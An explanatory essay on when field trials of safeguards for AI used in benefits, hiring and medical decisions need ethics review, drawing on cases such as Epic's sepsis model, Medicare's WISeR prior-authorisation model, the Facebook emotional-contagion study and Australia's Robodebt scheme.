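# Ethical review of field trials that test AI safeguards on real decisions about benefits, jobs and care

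## Testing AI safeguards on real decisions

Government agencies, employers and hospitals use AI to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview and which patient a doctor sees first. These systems make mistakes, so the organisations that run them add safeguards to prevent harmful errors or catch them in time, such as having a clerk or a second program check the output. Often the only way to learn whether a safeguard works is to try it on real cases, which involve people who did not volunteer for an experiment. Some of them could lose income, work or treatment if the trial is badly designed. Medicine has dealt with this kind of problem for about fifty years through ethics committees, which review research on people before it starts. Trials of AI safeguards do not fit this system well, partly because an agency that adjusts its own procedures may not consider that research.

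### Decisions and safeguards

A consequential decision is one that changes a person's access to something important. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets out a detailed version of this idea, covering decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, including the renewal of benefits. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP notes in *A view from DC* (2026) that California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, and that the Colorado act replaces a broader 2024 law that the state never put into practice.

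Three examples show the range of decisions involved. A benefits agency's software marks an application as suspicious, and the agency withholds payment while it investigates. An employer's software ranks 400 job-seekers, and the recruiter reads the top 40 applications. A hospital's software scores patients on their risk of a dangerous infection, and nurses check on those with high scores. The benefits applicant, the job-seekers and the patients are the decision subjects.

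The Colorado definition excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. This matters for the benefits case because the act may not cover a payment hold that starts with a fraud score, even though the family still has to wait for the money.

Human review is the most familiar safeguard. Colorado's fairly demanding version of "meaningful human review" requires reviewers to have the authority to override the decision, be trained, look at the primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output and not simply default to it. An agency can arrange most of that on paper, but it has to measure reviewers' behaviour to find out whether they default to the machine.

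Another option is a second automated check, a separate program that examines the original system's output and either releases doubtful cases or returns them. If its makers trained it on the same flawed records as the original system, it will repeat the same errors, and this can go unnoticed. A bias correction changes the scores or the cut-off so that errors fall more evenly on different groups. It may lower wrongful rejections in one group and raise them in another, by amounts that depend on who applies.

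Other safeguards apply to the process around a decision or come after it. In *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the law firm Hunton summarizes the White House budget office's requirements for US agencies. When AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, agencies must test it before deployment, assess its impacts, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and pause any system that does not comply.

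### An agency with a second check

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit applications a month and its AI holds 700 of them (7%) for investigation. Half of the holds are wrong, so 350 people, or 3.5% of applicants, have to wait for money they are entitled to. These figures are invented for illustration.

A vendor now offers a second check that rereads every held file and releases those that look sound. It might halve the wrongful holds, from 350 a month to 175, or 1.75% of applicants. That would spare 2,100 people a year a wrongful hold. If the check also left all the correct holds in place, total monthly holds would fall from 700 to 525, and the share that are wrongful would fall from half to a third.

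The check may not work as hoped. It may also release files that deserved investigation; if it releases one in ten of the 350 correct holds, 35 improper claims a month will go ahead. It may delay every held file by a few days. Caseworkers who used to read held files carefully may start to rely on the check and miss errors they once caught. The vendor cannot rule out this last effect by running the program on old files, because that would not show how caseworkers respond to the check.

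### What is on trial, and in what order

People use the word "pilot" for different kinds of trial. An agency that has no AI system and tries one out is testing the system itself. The natural comparison is with caseworkers working alone, and every additional wrongful hold is a harm caused by the trial. The agency with the second check is testing a safeguard. Its AI already holds 700 applications a month and would do so without the trial, so the trial's effect is the difference that the check makes.

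Some organisations test a system and its safeguard together. For example, a hospital might introduce an infection alert along with a rule that a nurse must confirm each alert. If patients do better, nobody can tell whether the alert or the nurse's check caused the improvement. To find out, the hospital would have to run the alert without the nurse's check on some wards, which a reviewer would find the hardest arrangement to approve.

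Tests usually run in an order that exposes people gradually. For the second check it would look like this:

1. Past data: the agency runs the check on last year's 8,400 held files, whose outcomes it already knows.
2. Shadow test: the check runs on this month's applications, but nobody who decides them sees its output.
3. Live pilot: the check's output affects real holds, for a limited number of applicants or a limited time.
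4. Randomised trial: chance determines which held files get the check, and the agency compares what happens to the two groups, a design that depends on equipoise (real uncertainty among informed people about which group is better off).

For decision subjects, the most important distinction is between a shadow test and a live pilot, because a test can change what happens to them only once it goes live. Colorado's legislators made the same distinction when they exempted from developers' duties anyone who builds and uses a system solely for research in which the system plays no part in a consequential decision.

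For medical devices, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, propose a similar sequence of tests. A developer would first validate a device on varied past data, before authorisation. A study of at least 500 people in the ordinary clinical workflow would follow, with safety measures fixed in advance. Then a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people would measure patient outcomes. They chose 500 partly for practical reasons. About three quarters of the registered trials they found were smaller than that, which they considered too small to show whether a device works worse for some groups.

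### Why laboratory results do not settle the matter

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

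Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC, the usual measure for such models, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63, based on the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

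The counts are more informative than the AUC. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and staff had to evaluate about eight alerted patients to find one who went on to have sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis, or 7%, were flagged by the model and had not been given antibiotics in time by their doctors. In those cases, an alert had a clear chance to add to ordinary care.

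Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. But clinicians miss cases, and an alert that comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use. The Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened, and the AUC fell. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts; Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

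The benefits agency could make the same mistake. If it tests the second check on old files and treats the investigators' past findings as the truth, it will mark the check as correct when the check agrees with an investigator who was wrong.

Past data can still be useful, though. The Michigan study looked back at past hospital stays and exposed the problem without putting any more patients at risk. Unlike Epic's figures, it used patients from a hospital where the model was in use, and it defined the outcome better. Even so, one hospital's result does not carry over to the next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

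Epic released a second, clearly better version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and reported AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The sites still varied widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss far more cases than it expected or be overwhelmed by alerts. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

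To reduce excessive alerts, the team also simulated a safeguard that silences repeat alerts for eight hours. It cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations, many of which may run several hospitals, still used the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently and in parallel before either influenced care. The hospitals already depended on the alerts, so the new version went live while the old one ran in the background. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients died. A model can rank patients well without saving lives if staff ignore the alerts or would have acted just as quickly without them.

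That question is seldom answered. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials and published results for all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, posted results for 12, and only three that had tested outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or some other indirect measure of benefit, and 32 had industry sponsors. One reason is that manufacturers usually bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which does not require a new clinical trial.

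Three is probably an undercount. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's device summaries, some of which were not available in full. This method could easily miss trials that began after authorisation, although a separate search of the medical literature may have caught some. The count also excludes manufacturers' private studies. The researchers had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the count cannot show that AI devices are worse tested. But even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still lack a test of patient benefit.

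### Ethics committees and the Belmont principles

An ethics committee reads the plan for a study on people and decides whether it may go ahead. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. According to Kathleen Murphy's *Collaborating with the Institutional Review Board (IRB)*, an American board has at least five members, including some non-scientists, and can approve a study, require changes, monitor it or refuse it. Members weigh psychological, social, legal and economic harms, such as the loss of a month's income, as well as physical ones.

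The level of scrutiny depends on the risk. Staff or individual members can review studies of minimal risk, in which the likely harm is no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. The full board must meet to review riskier studies or to reject any study. The board asks whether the design is sound and avoids needless risk, whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge the study could produce, whether the choice of subjects is fair, and whether the researchers will obtain consent or have grounds for not doing so. The boards at all four health systems approved the 2026 sepsis study and waived consent, reasoning that secondary research of this kind carried minimal risk.

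A board does not manage funding or negotiate data contracts, Murphy notes, and its authority covers only activities that meet the legal definition of research. The World Health Organization adds in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) that committees examine AI studies too early, may lack the expertise to judge them, and may never see the work of private companies.

American boards take their three principles from *The Belmont Report* (1979), which a national commission wrote after a series of scandals. In the best known, the Tuskegee study, researchers tracked untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it became generally available.

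Respect for persons means that people who can decide for themselves should choose whether to take part, with adequate information and without pressure. It also means protecting people who are less able to decide. Applicants for benefits can usually decide for themselves, but they need the money, so an applicant who can avoid a trial only by withdrawing the application has no real choice.

Beneficence is an obligation to avoid harm and to make the balance of benefit over harm as good as possible. The commission recognized that these two aims can conflict, since "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and learning it may expose someone to risk. The benefits agency faces this problem because it cannot find out whether the second check spares 175 people a month or merely delays 700 files without, at some stage, using the check on real applications.

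Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and gave welfare patients as one example. A trial of the second check on benefit applicants can meet that standard, because they are the people wrongful holds hurt and a working check would help. If the vendor mainly wanted data for a product it planned to sell to banks, the applicants would bear the risk for others' gain.

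## When a trial counts as research

In the United States, an ethics committee has to review a trial only if the trial meets a legal definition of research and the law covers whoever runs it. Whether a trial meets these conditions depends mostly on its purpose and funding. How much the people involved could lose does not affect the decision, so two trials that expose benefit applicants to the same delay can get very different scrutiny.

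### The definition

The federal regulation on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A systematic investigation follows a plan for collecting and analysing information. Knowledge is generalizable if it is meant to hold beyond the place where the investigators worked. The definition depends on what the investigators designed the project to do, so a study is still research if it finds nothing, and a manager who makes a useful discovery by accident has not done research.

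The project must also involve human subjects. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, defines a human subject as a living, identifiable person who receives the intervention under study or whose identifiable data or specimens the researchers use. Applicants whose held files go through the second automated check fit that definition, because the agency knows who they are and the check can change when they get their money.

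Suppose a university economist runs the trial of the second check. She randomly selects which of the month's 700 held files the check rereads, and she plans to publish the results so that other agencies can decide whether to buy a similar check. This is research, and her university's committee will expect a proposal.

The agency's operations team might run the same trial, with the same random split, to decide whether to renew the vendor's contract. Because the team wants to know what works in its own office, it can call the trial "quality improvement" and start without waiting for ethical review.

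The vendor might instead run the trial to find the best cut-off for releasing a file. It hopes to sell the check to other agencies, so it wants knowledge that applies to them too, which seems generalizable. But companies usually call such work product testing, and a vendor spending its own money may not have to decide whether the trial counts as research.

Families wait longer for money they are owed if the check delays files and doesn't release the sound ones, whichever of the three labels the trial has.

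### Quality improvement

Hospitals have the most experience with the boundary between research and quality improvement. J-PAL's *Navigating hospital Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)*, a guide from a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social policy, describes quality improvement as work to improve an organisation's own procedures, with a clinical or administrative purpose. Such work is not human subjects research and needs no committee review, although hospitals typically have an office that decides which projects qualify. A plan to publish does not by itself turn a project into research, but the Common Rule may apply if the project also has a research purpose.

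Randomising people does not by itself make a project research either. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, Leora Horwitz runs a laboratory that does randomised trials purely as quality improvement and finishes them in weeks. One project tested ways to improve telephone calls to patients after they leave hospital. Her team discussed its approach with the hospital's ethics committee beforehand, and the committee agreed that the projects were quality improvement. The team collects no personal identifiers and prefers services that already have more demand than places, so that the trial does not deny anyone a place they would otherwise have had.

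The second check would be harder to run that way. The agency could remove names before analysing the results, but it must know whose payment it is holding or releasing. The check is also not a scarce service that people are queuing for, and it might either help an applicant or delay the payment further.

J-PAL also notes that researchers can sometimes separate an improvement project from the study that evaluates it. The hospital makes the change as quality improvement, and a committee reviews only the evaluation. If the evaluation uses only existing records, it may qualify for a simplified review or an exemption. This is sensible when the change is harmless, but when the change can hurt people, the committee reviews the data analysis and not the trial that puts them at risk. J-PAL warns researchers not to use the quality improvement label to avoid ethical review, but this is only advice,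 and it depends on the honesty of whoever describes the project.

### Private companies and the Facebook study

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. Many universities and hospitals apply it to all their research as a matter of policy, but a company paying for its own trial usually doesn't have to follow it. Maryland is an exception, because a 2002 state law extends the federal standard to all research on people there. The FDA also has its own rules on human subjects for trials of medical products, regardless of who pays, but software that rereads benefit files is not a medical product.

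The best-known example is an experiment in which Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers did not ask users for permission to include them in the experiment and relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account.

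The ethics committee at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

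Cornell's reasoning was common. A university has to review a study only if its own researchers are "engaged" in research on human subjects, and committees often judge this by who handles the data. J-PAL gives the example of a kidney failure study that researchers at MIT, Harvard and Stanford designed and wrote up together. Only the MIT team could see individual records, so the committees found that only MIT was engaged. By the same logic, if the vendor of the second check ran a live trial and sent the economist only monthly totals, her university would not have to review it.

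The Facebook experiment probably did most users little or no harm. A month without income is much worse, but the vendor's trial would escape review for the same reason Facebook's did.

WHO distinguishes health research on AI tools from research that uses AI to analyse health data. It also considers how funders, scientific journals and regulators could oversee AI research. Their oversight may matter more than the committee's own rules when a company runs the trial. In the Facebook case, the journal was the only outside body that had something the researchers needed, which was publication, but it saw the paper long after the experiment had ended.

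### *Crane v. Mathews*

Government trials of benefit programs have a separate history, which begins with a Medicaid experiment in Georgia. Medicaid is the health insurance that US states and the federal government provide for people on low incomes. In 1975 Georgia asked for permission to charge its poorest recipients copayments of $2 for a visit to a doctor and half the state's cost for the first day in hospital, up to $25. Federal law prohibited such charges for essential services, but the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) waived the prohibition under Section 1115 of the Social Security Act, which allowed waivers for experiments likely to promote Medicaid's objectives.

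Recipients sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, in *Crane v. Mathews* (1976). They first argued that HEW had no authority to approve the project. The judge thought they were unlikely to win on that point and let the copayments begin. The recipients then added a claim that an ethics committee should have reviewed the experiment under HEW's own rules on human subjects.

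Georgia had certified that the copayments involved no human subjects, and HEW had accepted this. But HEW required a committee to review the surveys of doctors and patients that accompanied the experiment, because the questions might cause shame or embarrassment. The committee found that the patient survey could put people at risk, and Georgia made the changes the committee recommended.

The judge wrote that it "defies logic" to apply the rules to the survey but not to the fee. A copayment could stop poor people from seeking care they needed, and it forced families to choose between a doctor and other necessities. HEW's own expert had defined a human subject as a person "who is deliberately and personally imposed upon", and the judge found that the copayment imposed on people in this way. HEW replied that the fee put nobody at risk. The judge refused to consider that question because, once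 a project clearly involved human subjects, the rules left it to the committee.

HEW also warned that the ruling would end experiments that reduce benefits, because every recipient would have to consent. The judge answered that the rules required consent only from people a committee had found to be at risk, the people the rules were meant to protect. He added that Georgia might offer incentives to attract enough volunteers. He ordered the project to stop in 45 days unless a committee had reviewed it and Georgia had acted on any recommendations.

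The victory was narrow, since the judge upheld HEW's approval of the project and did not find that the copayments harmed anyone. *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments* compares the case with challenges in California and New York, where courts let similar experiments continue because the department had judged them useful to the programs. The Georgia recipients got further by invoking the human-subjects rules, but the department had written those rules and could change them.

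### The benefit program exemption

In 1982 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which succeeded HEW, stopped applying the rules to experiments like Georgia's. HHS argued in *Waiver of Requirements as Applied to Medicaid Demonstration Projects Involving Cost-Sharing* (1982) that any risk in these experiments came solely from the change in benefits, which Congress had authorised in section 1115. It concluded that the only appropriate test was whether the project was likely to promote Medicaid's objectives. This argument is weak because it shows only that the department may run the experiment, which the Georgia judge had already accepted. A lawful experiment can still be badly designed or harm people needlessly.

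A year later the department extended the exemption to research on public benefit programs generally. Most of the roughly 50 comments on the proposal came from groups that represented benefit recipients, and most opposed it, though several states supported it. HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1983) argued that state and federal officials already reviewed these projects and that review by an ethics committee would duplicate their work and be a burden. It added that the committees knew about medical and behavioural research, but program officials knew about eligibility rules and payment levels and regularly made decisions about them.

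A presidential commission on research ethics disagreed, saying that review by officials duplicated a committee's work only if the reviewers included people independent of the program's management. It was particularly worried about experiments that cut some people's benefits while others in the same situation kept theirs, and it proposed keeping those under committee review. HHS refused, saying that many of the projects, perhaps most, could be construed as reducing benefits in some way. HHS had a fair point about workload, but it was also admitting that the projects most in need of an outside opinion were common.

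HHS did add one protection, requiring written consent from each participant if the Secretary decided that a project endangered participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being. Congress had already attached a similar requirement to the department's funding.

The exemption is now section 46.104(d)(5) of the Common Rule, and its current text does not repeat the consent requirement. According to HHS, a project qualifies if a federal agency conducts, supports or approves it and it is designed to study, evaluate or improve a public benefit or service program, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. The agency must put the project on a public list before the research begins. The SSA, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, has the same exemption in its own rules.

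Older guidance from HHS, written for an earlier version of the exemption, adds four conditions:

- The program must deliver a public benefit or service.
- A specific federal law must authorise the project.
- No law may require an ethics committee to review it.
- The project must not involve significant physical invasions or intrusions on privacy.

None of these conditions concerns the loss of income or treatment. An institution may still require committee review of its own exempt research, and under the guidance, HHS staff should not discourage this. Congress can also require protection. In 1983 HHS accepted that some experiments with Supplemental Security Income, a cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, remained under the human-subjects rules because the law required informed consent wherever participants were at risk.

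If the agency with the second check is federal, its trial probably qualifies for the exemption because it studies a procedure for obtaining benefits, even if the economist runs it and publishes the results. The exemption does not apply to a state agency's trial that needs no federal approval or support. A committee reviewing such a trial may waive consent if the research would be impracticable without the waiver. A state's trial could therefore face more outside scrutiny than an identical federal one.

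### WISeR

Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, is now running a large experiment under these rules. The experiment, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It tests prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Traditional Medicare had used this for only a short list of services, and WISeR adds more than a dozen, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators.

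GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains how it works. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies do the reviews with help from AI. If a company refuses approval, Medicare denies the claim, though the doctor can resubmit the request and denied claims can be appealed. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

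WISeR has safeguards against wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must make the final decision on each refusal, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce the company's pay. WISeR is therefore a trial of both an AI-assisted system and its safeguards, on people who did not volunteer. If patients do badly, it will be hard to tell whether the AI, the clinicians or the financial incentive was responsible.

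Its legal basis is section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets HHS test new ways of paying for and delivering care that reduce spending while preserving or improving quality. The benefit program exemption names section 1115A. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs Medicare, states in *Innovation Models* that its models and demonstration projects are exempt from the Common Rule. In 2020 CMS described them as "research and demonstration projects", so it does not seem to rely on the argument that they are not research.

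The Common Rule therefore did not oblige CMS to send WISeR to an ethics committee. It is unclear whether any committee reviewed it voluntarily.

WISeR missed another outside check, review by Congress. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the notice announcing the model was a rule, which HHS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. HHS had considered the notice guidance and told some members and committees about it informally. Congress could have voted to disapprove the rule, but it would not have examined the trial's design the way an ethics committee does.

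The 1983 exemption relied on officials to look after participants. In WISeR's case, officials noticed problems after patients and doctors had begun to depend on the system. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. The Ohio company's online portal was not working by 5 February, a deadline CMS had already extended by a month. In Washington, CMS questioned the pattern of denials. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

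These letters show delay and disorder, but not how many patients went without care they needed. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. That delay is substantial, but the hospitals have to do the paperwork, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, and results from 16 hospitals in one state can't be generalized to the other five states. The EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, has released about 1,000 pages and says they include reports of harm to patients. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials said prior authorization can help reduce fraud and control costs.

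An ethics committee could have required a working portal and a tested system for sending letters before the trial started. It might not have thought of these requirements, since most committees know little about processing claims. It also could not have objected to prior authorization as a policy for Medicare. Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out that, under the Common Rule, committees should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

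Two attempts in Congress have failed to stop WISeR. Nelson Mullins' *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted in June 2026 to bar federal spending on it. That bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes that the EFF's lawsuit asks for records and does not try to halt the model. According to Hanson, WISeR was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and the next spending bill could give its opponents another chance to stop it.

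### Should risk decide?

Many of these oddities would disappear if the likely harm to participants determined who reviews a trial. The argument for this is that ethics review exists to protect people whom somebody else exposes to harm in order to learn something. A defender of the present boundary would say that the original reason was narrower. A doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, while a researcher also wants an answer and may be tempted to put that first, so research needs an outside check.

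But the organizations involved in many trials that nobody calls research also have divided loyalties. A WISeR company earns money when Medicare does not pay, and a benefits agency wants to catch improper claims as well as pay proper ones. If divided loyalty is the reason for reviewing research, it is also a reason for reviewing these trials.

The organiser's reasons for running a trial do not change what a participant stands to lose. A wrongly held payment leaves the rent unpaid whether the agency meant to publish its findings or only to renew a contract. Many quality improvement projects, such as the telephone calls at NYU Langone, are surely safer than research, so most can expect light review, but the few that are dangerous should still be reviewed.

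The argument also depends on the claim that purpose is too easy to manipulate. An agency can describe the same trial as an evaluation or as an operational improvement, and it has a reason to choose the description that brings less paperwork. This is less of a problem if someone independent decides the trial's status. According to Staats's *Institutional Review Board (IRB) proposals*, the committee rather than the researcher decides whether a university study is exempt. For benefit programs, though, HHS expects the part of the department that runs or funds the study to decide whether to use the exemption, and the department's research protection office can overrule that decision. CMS therefore makes the initial judgement about its own models.

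If these claims hold, trials that carry similar risks should face similar scrutiny, whether a university, an agency or a vendor runs them.

The main objection is that ethics committees would have too many changes to review. Agencies and hospitals constantly change forms, cut-offs and procedures, and almost any change could disadvantage somebody. If committees had to review every such change, they would have little time for dangerous studies, and small improvements would wait for months. Staats notes that proposals for full review are usually due about three weeks before a meeting and that some boards do not meet in summer. Reviewing a project like those at NYU Langone could take longer than the trial.

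This is a good argument against sending everything to a full committee, but it is much less convincing for a trial like WISeR. The Georgia court allowed 45 days for the whole process, from submission to changes in the project, which would be about 2% of WISeR's planned six years. HHS said in 1983 that, in its experience, committee review of benefit experiments was needlessly burdensome, but it published no figures on how long the reviews took or how often they changed a project.

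The number of trials that need review depends on where the threshold lies. A rule could send a trial to a committee only if it might stop or delay a person's income, job or treatment for longer than some set period. A shadow test of the second check would not need review under this rule, but a live pilot that could add a week to a payment hold might. HHS's reply to the presidential commission suggests that even this rule would cover a large share of benefit experiments, so committees would need more staff and members who understand benefits. Agencies would have to pay for this, but applicants are the ones harmed by mistakes in unreviewed trials.

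A threshold for trials would still not apply if the agency bought the second check and used it on every held file at once without measuring anything, because there would be no trial to review.

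## Untested deployment as the alternative to a trial

Refusing a trial protects people only if whatever happens instead is better for them. An agency that cannot test a new system may drop it, but it may also use it on everyone and never find out how often it is wrong. Four systems that governments in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands used to detect welfare fraud or overpayments went badly wrong. The largest produced unlawful debts for more than 400,000 people.

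### Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff then checked the most suspicious files by hand, about 20,000 a year (official inquiry overview, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023). From 2015 to November 2019, Robodebt replaced much of this checking with a calculation called income averaging.

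The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the figures did not match, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not owed the government a debt, which it could take from later benefits, a tax refund or a bank account.

Averaging goes wrong when earnings are uneven. A student might earn $13,000 from July to December, then stop working and claim benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Spread over the 26 fortnights of the Australian tax year, the $13,000 becomes $500 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden $6,500. Peter Whiteford, who analysed data from a different department, Social Services, for the inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had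 warned about averaging in 2017, but he told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*) that at the time he could hardly believe the government was doing it.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of those people.

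Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations that the Robodebt proposal was going forward without testing. A pilot began in April 2015, and the department launched the online version in September 2016. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. A pilot can easily miss both faults. If officials judge it by the money it recovers, averaging will look like a success, because people also pay debts they don't owe.

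The department could have run a better test at little expense, without sending anyone a letter, by applying the averaging calculation to files its staff had already checked by hand and comparing the two sets of debts. Staff had picked those files because an overpayment was likely, which would have made averaging look more accurate than it was, so the department would also have needed a random sample of other files. The legal fault was a matter for lawyers, and measuring accuracy could not have settled it.

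Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. Beach found that the government kept it going despite legal advice that it could not base debts on averaging and despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting the method. The tribunal could overturn a debt if the person appealed, but it could not end the scheme. The Royal Commission also examined the roles of government lawyers, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, who might have acted as checks but either did not or could not.

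Redress took years. The government decided in 2020 to cancel all debts that relied on averaging, and in 2022 it paid out about $112 million under a first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. New evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It adds $475 million and covers a new group, people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone with a Robodebt.

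About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). Individual payments will vary, but they will average about $3,500 after the litigation funder takes its $35 million. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill to keep the compensation from reducing anyone's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

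### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the unemployment insurance software it launched in October 2013. MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which could make people appear to have earned money while they were out of work. It then sent questions to online accounts that many workers no longer checked, and could find those who did not answer guilty of fraud without anyone reading the file. The state falsely accused 40,000 people, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

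It is unclear how thoroughly Michigan tested MiDAS before using it, but a very small test would have been enough to reveal its errors. When the state later rechecked about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone, it reversed 93% of them. At that rate, a clerk who rechecked 20 random findings would have found 18 or 19 wrong on average. The unemployment agency could have done this in the first week, before it collected any penalties.

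The agency could also switch off automatic findings, and it did so in 2015, the year Australia began its pilot of averaging. People who had lost money sued. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to decide whose claims to investigate for fraud, and foreign nationality counted against a parent. The Pulitzer Center reports that over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It often demanded the whole year's benefit back, even when a family had made only a small mistake, which drove many families into debt.

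The Dutch tax authority could have tested its algorithm by investigating a random sample of childcare benefit claims alongside the ones it flagged. This would have shown whether flagged parents broke the rules more often than others, and whether investigators wrongly accused foreign parents more often than Dutch ones. The test would not have fixed the harsh repayment rule, which caused much of the damage and had nothing to do with AI.

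A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts, any of which could have intervened. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each.

Rotterdam's system scored welfare recipients on their risk of fraud, using their age, sex, marital status, language skills and a social worker's impression of their ability to persuade others. Young mothers who were not native Dutch speakers tended to score as high risk. Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man* reports experts' view that the score was only slightly better than random selection at choosing whom to investigate.

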